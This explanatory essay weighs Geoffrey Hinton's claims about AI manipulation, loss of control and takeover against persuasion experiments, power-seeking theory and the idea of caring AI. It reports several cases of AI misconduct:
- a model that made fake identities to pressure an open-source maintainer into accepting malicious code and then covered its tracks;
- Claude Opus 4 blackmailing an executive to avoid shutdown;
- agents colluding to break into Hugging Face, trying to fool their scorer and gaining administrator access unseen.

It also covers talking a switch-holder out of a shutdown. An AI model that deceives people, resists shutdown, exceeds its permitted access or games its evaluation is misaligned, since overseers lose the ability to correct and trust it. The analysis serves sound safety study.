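In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to distinguish between two directions in which their whiskers were moved. Only one direction brought a reward, but the upper dendrites became more selective for both equally. Exposure to the movements alone didn't have this effect. The dendrites had apparently come to represent what mattered in the task, which a reward signal alone would not explain.

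Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on a neuron's upper dendrites grew stronger if they were active together with their neighbours. Synapses on its lower dendrites grew stronger if they were active when the neuron itself fired, as Hebb proposed. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced strengthening on the lower dendrites but did not affect it on the upper ones.

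In an ordinary artificial network, every weight follows the same learning rule. Backpropagation is still possible in a neuron with two rules, because together they could change its synapses in roughly the direction of the gradient. But having two rules makes it harder to treat a neuron as one unit with a list of weights. *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, describes evidence that one branch of a human dendrite can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is active, a task that normally requires a hidden layer.

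### What this does to Hinton's comparison

Experiments have shown that neurons in the mouse cortex can receive signals suited to their individual roles, but not that a brain calculates a gradient or sends errors back through many stages. *Adjoint propagation of error signal through modular recurrent neural networks* (February 2026) says there is "no conclusive evidence" that biological networks send errors back along their forward pathways.

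If the cortex approximates backpropagation, as Hinton and his colleagues suggested in 2020, machines and brains learn in much the same way. Hinton could still argue that machines learn better because they calculate the gradient exactly. That precision seems to matter little for recognizing digits but a lot for ImageNet. Machines' advantage in knowledge would then come mostly from size, experience and pooling what they learn.

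If the brain uses some other method, that method could be better or worse than backpropagation, perhaps depending on the task. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. All three matter to engineers, but an animal doesn't run on graphics processors and can't average its experience over millions of examples before it acts. Song and colleagues expect that analog hardware could greatly speed up the settling that prospective configuration requires, perhaps enough to make the method faster than backpropagation.

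## Would more intelligent systems manipulate people?

Hinton's warning about takeover depends on what a very intelligent machine could get people to do, not on how brains learn. His best-known images for this come from EmTech, including the machine that has read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and the two-year-old offered peas or cauliflower. Brown reports his answer to the objection that a program has no hands: "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Hinton added that if you can manipulate people, you can "invade a building in Washington without ever ...", evidently a reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

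### The person who holds the switch

Hinton uses the claim that AI could manipulate people to answer those who suggest simply turning a dangerous system off. When Scott Pelley suggested this on *60 Minutes*, Hinton replied, "They will be able to manipulate people, right?", according to CBS News' transcript. In October 2025 the comedian Jon Stewart asked him why anyone should fear something people can destroy by unplugging it. According to a transcript by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said the system would talk to "the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" and persuade him that this was a very bad idea.

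On *Firing Line* in November 2026, in Ifeng's translation, Hinton argued that a person would have to control any kill switch, because nobody would want the AI to control it. He said a superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion, and would explain to that person, very convincingly, why pressing the switch would be a mistake.

A system can talk someone out of shutting it down only if it can reach them and they are willing to listen. Someone with orders to cut the power before hearing any arguments would be hard to persuade, however eloquent the system. But few companies would give such orders about a product that earns them billions. They would more likely hold days of meetings before deciding to shut down a major model, and the engineers would want to ask the model why it had behaved as it did, which would make its answers part of the evidence.

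People may also keep a system running even if it hasn't planned for them to. Protests made OpenAI restore GPT-4o in 2025, and GPT-4o didn't need to arrange them. But if a system did have the goal of staying on, making millions of people fond of it could help.

### Ability and inclination

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and it can be entirely honest. Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, and it doesn't require a false statement. A parent who offers a child peas or cauliflower tells no lie, but manipulates the child by not mentioning that they could refuse both. Likewise, an engineer could confirm that every sentence a system wrote was true and still be manipulated by it.

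A system may also be able to manipulate people without being inclined to. Having read Machiavelli is evidence only of the ability, and fairly weak evidence, since people who study him don't generally gain political power. On *60 Minutes*, Hinton claimed only the ability, saying that such systems "will be able to" manipulate people. In its headline, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) predicts that such a system will do so to avoid a shutdown, which is a claim about conduct. Hinton does make that further claim elsewhere, but he bases it on the incentive to gain control, not on what the system has read.

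Experiments on persuasion measure ability, because the researchers tell the system to persuade.

### Personal information and size

Hinton told Stewart that once a system has enough information about somebody, it knows what will trigger them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, supports him. They had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters, human and machine, a few facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political party. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human debater 64 per cent of the time. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

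A much larger experiment found that personal information made AI models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Giving a model the person's own explanation of their views, or training it on their demographic details, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Nobody tested the effect of much more extensive personal information, such as years of someone's private messages.

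Size mattered more, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, gaining another ten points would take roughly two million times as much computing. This seems to weaken the idea that persuasiveness will keep growing with intelligence.

However, computing isn't the same as intelligence, and some ways of making a model more persuasive take less computing. Two versions of GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the trend predicts from 100 times the computing. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change someone's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised a small free model, with 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o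 versions. So a developer or a political campaign doesn't need a superintelligent system to have a persuasive one.

### Against paid people and experts

Early comparisons of language models with human persuaders gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which models did as well or better and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. A weakness of many such studies is that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard.

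*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in conversations with quiz takers. The researchers assigned each persuader an answer to argue for, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time with people.

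Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it argued for a wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. This fell to 62.4 per cent when a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1 per cent when Claude did. Most answers were still right, but Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did. DeepSeek v3, tested later, had no significant overall advantage over human persuaders, though it too was better than they were at misleading people.

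*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used better human opponents. It compared six models with four groups of people in written conversations about British policy, which lasted about 14 minutes. One group was tournament winners, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed for three weeks. Another was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight paid hours to prepare. A third group was canvassers from a fundraising firm, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

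| Human persuaders | Average change in the listener's view, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved listeners by about 13 points on average, more than the estimated effect of any of the 275 laypeople and debaters. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still moved listeners 4.1 points more than they did.

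In another test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Many claims, true or false

In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which doesn't look much like Machiavellian manipulation. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the basic instruction.

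The models' advantage seems to come mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

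The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and listeners were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Accuracy varied widely among the models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But in the 2025 experiments, the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Training that rewards a model only for changing minds does not favor accurate claims over invented ones.

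On *Firing Line*, Hinton said that AI was already roughly at human level in persuading people and still improving. His estimate is too low for written conversations between strangers, since AI beat every kind of human expert in the 2026 experiments, but it is about right when AI is limited to human speed. People may do better when speaking aloud or meeting face to face, which the experiments didn't test. Friends and family doctors may also be harder for AI to beat than strangers.

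### From an opinion to a switch

The effects fade. In a follow-up to the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. People who had talked to either AI or the canvassers about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous.

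Even a temporary effect could be enough to stop people from switching a system off. The donors had already given their money by the time the effect wore off, and a system that needed one more afternoon to finish copying itself elsewhere would only have to make people hesitate for that long. To keep someone on its side for years, it would have to keep talking to them.

Some evidence suggests that people learn to resist. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often after they had stayed confident in a right answer while it argued for a wrong one, with the rate falling from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. They didn't become warier of human persuaders in the same way. A system that always told the truth but left things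 out would be harder to catch.

Unlike an engineer guarding a shutdown switch, the paid volunteers were also giving views on British policy, and little depended on their answers. The researchers in 2026 didn't tell them whether they were talking to a machine, whereas the engineer would know and would have good reason to be suspicious. It would therefore probably be harder for today's AI to talk someone out of a shutdown than the experiments suggest. But Hinton's claim is about systems far more capable than any in these experiments, and no experiment can yet test one.

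### A model that invented people

Evidence of an inclination to manipulate people comes from an accident during a hacking exercise in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had asked several of them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, as was AISI's standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's usual protections against misuse for hacking were off.

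AISI ran the exercise 122 times. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's account. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*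 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said that the maintainer refused to approve the code and that the institute knew of no harm.

Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone outside the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested an obvious defence, that the model thought these people were part of the simulation, by replaying the situation in a simulated copy. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets weren't real, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos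 5.

This is much better evidence for Hinton's view than the reading list. A model deceived and pressured a stranger because he was an obstacle to its goal, which is how Hinton expects manipulation to arise. But the task was to break into something, which encouraged bad behaviour, and the false identities come from one run. The model also wasn't trying to prevent a shutdown.

The attempt also failed, because one alert person was enough to stop it. The model chose manipulation by itself, whereas the models in the persuasion experiments were skilled at persuasion and followed instructions to use that skill.

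### More than one switch

Hinton talks about one person with one switch, but a company could give switches to several people. Whether this helps depends on how many of them must agree to a shutdown. Suppose a system has a 48 per cent chance of persuading each of five people not to shut it down. That was AI's success rate with opponents in the 2026 experiments, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic. If any one of the five can shut the system down, it must persuade all of them, and its chance is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5 per cent. If all five must agree to a shutdown, it needs to persuade only one, and its chance is 1 − 0.52⁵, or about 96 per cent. Requiring everyone's consent might look cautious, but it would make the system more likely to avoid shutdown than if one person held the only switch.

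The calculation wrongly assumes that each person decides separately. If one of them changes sides, the others may follow, and an argument that persuades one engineer may well persuade a colleague with the same training. Mythos 5's false identities exploited a related weakness by making one program look like several people, so the five would also need to know that the colleagues urging them to wait were real.

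A company could also use a timer that cuts a system's power every evening unless two people renew it. The system could then no longer stay on just by keeping people hesitating, as it could with an ordinary switch. This avoids the first step of Hinton's argument, because a simple timer can't be persuaded. The people who set the timer still can be, and they may need little persuasion if customers are complaining about the interruptions.

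A company might also reduce the risk of manipulation by limiting how much a system can write to anyone who can turn it off, since slowing AI to human speed removed its advantage over the best debaters. But that result comes from models of 2025 and 2026, and a superintelligence might need fewer words to persuade someone. It could also manipulate their managers or the public instead.

AI could also help the people who control the off switch. Truthful advice from Claude raised quiz takers' scores from 70.2 to 82.4 per cent, a gain nearly as large as the loss it caused when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test a truthful model against a deceptive one on the same question, so the results don't show which would persuade more people. The adviser would also have to be honest. A second copy of the suspect model would be a bad choice because it would have the same weights and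 probably the same faults.

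## Can the less intelligent control the more intelligent?

A machine could escape control by persuading whoever holds the switch, but Hinton also argues more generally that people can't stay in charge of something much smarter than they are. Fortune (2025) reported his two arguments for this from a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton said that smart AI agents would very quickly develop two subgoals, "to stay alive" and "to get more control". He also said that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

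The subgoals are a reason to expect machines to compete with people for control, and the shortage of examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is a reason to expect people to lose. Hinton's argument needs both points, because losing such a contest wouldn't matter if no machine ever sought control, and a machine that did seek it would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe if people could reliably control smarter things.

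### Mother and baby

According to Common Dreams, Hinton asked on BBC radio in December 2024 how many examples listeners knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He said there were "very few", and that a baby controlling its mother was "about the only example" he knew. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes an exchange in which he put the question to the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, this time about a "much smarter thing" and a "much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered "Zero."

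Hinton has been inconsistent about the gap in intelligence between mother and baby. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded that same December, he says there is "not much difference in intelligence". On *Firing Line* in November 2026, in Ifeng's translation, he said the mother is much more intelligent than the baby. Either description is defensible, since a mother can plan and a baby can't, but the baby has the same kind of brain and will catch up in about 20 years. If the difference is small, though, the example has little relevance to superintelligence.

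The claim that the baby controls the mother is also doubtful. It can get her to feed, change and hold it by crying, because evolution made the sound hard for her to ignore. But it can't get out of a bath or a vaccination. The mother decides where they live and when the baby goes to bed, and she often overrules it for its own good. She looks after it because she cares about it, so the baby is closer to being cared for than to being in charge.

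This strengthens Hinton's argument from examples by removing his one exception. It also means that a baby can do well without being in control, which is the idea behind his proposal to design machines that care about people.

### Employers, voters and parasites

Employers are an obvious counterexample. A hospital manager directs surgeons who know far more medicine, and a minister with no scientific training can run a nuclear programme. Voters, most of whom are no cleverer than the people they elect, can vote out a government.

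The differences in intelligence here are tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind. The manager also has help from people about as clever as the surgeons. If a surgeon steals, accountants, police officers and other surgeons help deal with it. A president who ignores an election result needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. People might likewise control one superintelligence with the help of others, provided the machines didn't side with one another.

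Parasites are a better match for the size of the gap in intelligence. One fungus, which has no intelligence, makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on a leaf before it dies, which helps the fungus spread its spores. However, the fungus controls only this narrow set of behaviours, and that ability took a very long time to evolve. It also works by interfering directly with the ant's body, not by outwitting the ant.

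Engineers can read and change every weight in a neural network. Anthropic's researchers made a model name the wrong state capital by replacing a few of its internal features for Texas. No employer can do this to an employee, and Hinton's examples leave out this advantage. However, finding the features that make a model seek control would be much harder than finding the ones for Texas.

AI provides another counterexample. Chess programs have been better than the world champion for decades, yet people can easily turn them off. Hinton says AI is now better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians, but people still decide which problems it works on. He could reply that general intelligence, especially the ability to plan and persuade, matters more than skill in one subject. That is reasonable, but it leaves very few cases to generalise from.

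The clearest cases with a large gap in general intelligence involve people and other animals. People control dogs and cattle, and gorillas survive only where people let them. These examples amount to one case because humans are the dominant species in all of them. Among other animals, the more intelligent species mostly ignore or eat the less intelligent ones rather than control them, as with crows and pigeons.

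Less intelligent animals rarely control more intelligent ones, partly because animals rarely control one another. Claremont McKenna College's summary of Gardels's essay attributes to Hinton the stronger claim that history contains little evidence of lesser intelligences escaping domination by a superior one. The pigeons are evidence against that claim. The examples support the claim that nobody has kept control of something much smarter before, which is a good reason to be cautious but a poor basis for predicting what will happen.

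None of these weaker parties built the stronger one, either. In his Nobel interview, Hinton said that some people expect to stay in control because they will have made the machines. He answered that makers influence a network much as parents influence a child, through reward, punishment and, above all, example. He complained that developers train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers.

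### Why control is useful

Others made the argument from subgoals long before Hinton. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He wrote that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. All of this would help it play chess. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

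The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents would probably try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve technology and acquire resources, because these would help with a very wide range of goals. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system kind.

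Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example gives the idea. Suppose a system can switch itself off, or stay on and then choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. Its goal consists of a score between 0 and 1 for each of the four endings. If the scores are random, each ending is equally likely to have the highest one. Staying on is therefore the best choice for three-quarters of all possible goals. With n outcomes available to a running system, the share is

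n / (n + 1)

which is 99 per cent when n is 99.

Turner's team defined the power of a position as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. In this example, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random score, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three. So for most goals, the best choice also keeps more power.

The proof assumes that the system chooses perfectly in a world it knows completely, and that it cares about where it ends up, not just about its next reward. It also requires the options on one side to include a match for every option on the other. "Most goals" means most possible goals, but developers try hard to select particular ones. If they managed to train a system to prefer being off whenever someone asks, it would not matter that most other goals favour staying on.

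Turner and Prasad Tadepalli weakened the first of these conditions in 2022. They showed that perfect choices aren't necessary if changing the system's goal could redirect it towards any of the outcomes about equally easily. The theorem doesn't establish whether training a large neural network works like that.

### From useful to sought

An agent may not seize power even if power would help it achieve its goals. A million pounds would help almost anyone achieve almost anything, but few people rob banks, because they might get caught, they think stealing is wrong, or they have enough money for what they want to do. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad raises the related objection that keeping one's options open is very different from seeking enough power to disempower humanity, which is what Hinton warns about.

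J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also by assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more options later. He didn't find a similar bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

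Whether a system would gain by trying to take control depends heavily on the risk of failure. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of completing its task by ordinary means and would have a 99 per cent chance if it first took control of everything relevant, but people will end the task if they catch it trying. The attempt is then worthwhile only if it has more than about a 96 per cent chance of success (0.95 divided by 0.99). A system of roughly human ability would therefore do better to use ordinary means.

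But a much more capable system might well have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He argues that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals, so the claim that agents pursue power by default predicts little about ordinary agents. It predicts more about agents with a good prospect of nearly absolute power, the kind that worry Hinton.

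If the system can't complete its task by ordinary means, it also has a reason to try even when it is likely to get caught, because any chance of success is better than none.

### LeCun and the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks that fears of takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 he gave the example of orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people but live mostly alone and, he said, have no desire to dominate. (Adult male orangutans do fight one another, so they are not ideal for his purpose.)

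Hinton agrees that machines have no evolved drives, but argues that a system could still take control because doing so would help it achieve its goals. Ma reports that in September 2026 Hinton said more intelligent systems might be safer if their main concern were people's well-being, but that their main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

LeCun therefore needs a further claim, that people will choose the goals well and build in limits. On *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton summarised this view as "We'll build them to be obedient", in The Singju Post's transcript. Hinton called this view extreme, and said the same of Yudkowsky's certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the design LeCun has in mind, a machine can act only by planning towards objectives, and within limits, that its builders set. Today's chatbots don't work that way, so LeCun's reassurance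 is about machines that companies could build rather than the ones they are building, which are the ones that worry Hinton.

Hinton also cites tests in which AI resorted to blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email. A model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the test shows that a model may resort to blackmail under those conditions but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary work.

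### The break-in at Hugging Face

By late 2026 Hinton had a real example. In October he told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to one another as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that the newspaper placed this remark alongside July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

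OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended each agent to work alone on a practice target, without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk.

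Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that couldn't succeed honestly had little to lose by cheating. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

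Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

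The researchers didn't have time to check the sorting in detail. Still, the 66 are the best evidence in this case for the argument from subgoals, because these agents sought access that might be useful without being told to get it. OpenAI says some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into other machines to get better at chess no longer seems far-fetched.

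The agents may not have worked all this out from scratch. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. If taking extra access raises a model's score, training can make it a habit, so a model can come to seek control whether or not it ever reasons that control is useful in general.

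The agents were less attached to staying alive than Hinton's two subgoals would suggest. Some volunteered to end their runs early, which probably meant failing their tasks, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One decided that its prospects were already close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". This fits the theory better than it may seem, because survival is a subgoal only insofar as it helps an agent reach its goal, and an agent that expects to fail anyway has little use for it.

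Hinton's account of the incident is somewhat overstated. On *Firing Line*, in Ifeng's translation, he said the agents had in effect tampered with the program that decided their reward. They tried to, but Wijk and colleagues found no general way of fooling the scorer that had worked by 13 July, the end of the period they examined. The effort was also pointless, because the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours. They kept trying to fool the scorer because they wrongly believed it would check how they got those answers. In Ma's account of the September interview, the agents also conspired to deceive human researchers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

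A few agents refused to take part because the attack was "clearly unethical". Others were willing to attack a company's servers but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access, because it would mean manipulating a real person. Some agents considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

Platformer reports that Cotra wrote that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A reader commented on the Redwood Research blog that the path from seeking a score to seeking power is "a coherent threat model", but "not a conclusion established by this incident". The reader's logic is right. The agents sought control of computers for the sake of a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over people. The test rewarded hacking, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the same model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could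 fall more than a hundredfold with the set-up that ChatGPT's users get.

Later events make Cotra's alarm easier to understand. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period that she and her colleagues examined, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring detected this on 19 July, and the company began stopping the runs. One of its teams had already seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had programs that monitored the reasoning of many of its models, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August, after its investigation, would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

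## The proposal to give AI maternal instincts

On 12 August 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton concluded that if people can't stay in charge of something much smarter than they are, what happens to them depends on what it wants. He said companies were trying to keep people "dominant" and AI "submissive", and that this would fail because much smarter systems would find ways around it. He proposed instead building "maternal instincts" into AI models so that "they really care about people", as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as saying, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants."

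For this to work, the baby doesn't have to control its mother, as long as she wants it to flourish.

The idea has made him more hopeful. In May 2023 he said it wasn't clear that there was a solution. By December 2025, according to GZERO Media (2025), he thought people might coexist with smarter machines that truly cared about them. He also sees a chance for international cooperation because, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports, every country wants AI to support people rather than replace them. Cooperation works best if a country can share how it makes AI caring without revealing what makes its AI clever.

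At the Sana AI Summit in New York in May 2026, Hinton complained that companies were competing only on intelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes him as saying that developers could still make beings that care about people, "but nobody's putting much effort into that". He said that someone who wanted to make a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer, while someone interested in humanity's future would try many ways of developing better beings. On *Firing Line* in November, in Ifeng's translation, he said that caring AI was possible but that researchers knew little about it and had hardly begun to study it. He had told the Las Vegas audience fifteen months earlier that he didn't know how to do it technically, and he still had no method to offer.

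### What makes mothers care

A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids newborn pups, and may attack them. Late in pregnancy, hormones including oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin change how her brain responds to pups, so soon after the birth she licks them and carries them back to the nest. Rats can also come to care for pups without these hormonal changes. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt showed that both males and virgin females began to look after pups after living with them for about a week.

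In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found a small group of neurons in the mouse brain that controls much of parental behaviour. When they activated these neurons in males that would normally attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. This is encouraging for Hinton's proposal because it shows that a small mechanism can redirect a complicated animal's behaviour. *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) recommends that AI developers adopt the brain's general arrangement, in which a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

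Kinship is harder to carry over. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule from 1964 says that natural selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, r is 1/2. For a machine and a person it is 0, so no benefit to the person would be large enough.

Hamilton's rule explains why care evolved, but mothers don't calculate relatedness before caring for their young. Adoptive parents love children unrelated to them, and a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Once the mechanism for care exists, it can therefore extend to outsiders. In animals, though, selection maintains that mechanism, because mothers who lack it leave fewer descendants. In machines, only people's choices about which models to keep running would maintain it. If superintelligences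 compete for resources, as Hinton fears, those that devote fewer resources to looking after people might have an advantage.

Mothers and babies also want different things, for reasons Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose another month of milk gives an infant a benefit B and reduces its mother's ability to raise other children by C. She is equally related to all her children, so selection favours weaning once C is greater than B. The infant is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so it does better to keep feeding until C is greater than 2B. Between those two points, the infant demands milk that the mother refuses to give. An AI that looked after eight billion people would face such conflicts constantly, and Hinton's example of one mother with one baby doesn't show whose interests should take priority.

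Maternal care has limits, too. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment depends partly on her circumstances, including how much help she has. Parents in eighteenth-century Europe left large numbers of newborns at foundling homes, where many died. Mothers can also be fierce towards outsiders, as nursing rats are when a stranger approaches the nest. An AI devoted to the citizens of one country might be dangerous to everyone else.

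A machine with power over everyone would therefore need an attachment to people broader and steadier than the one evolution gave mothers, and strong enough to outweigh any concern it had for itself. In a clip described in 智能枢纽's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), Hinton says humans are finished if the machine doesn't care more about them than about itself.

### Caring about the baby or about the crying

In the nineteenth century, many parents gave crying babies Mrs Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which contained morphine. It stopped the crying but killed some of the babies. The parents cared about their children and didn't know what was in the syrup. A machine that cared only about stopping the crying would have no objection to the syrup, even if it knew about the morphine.

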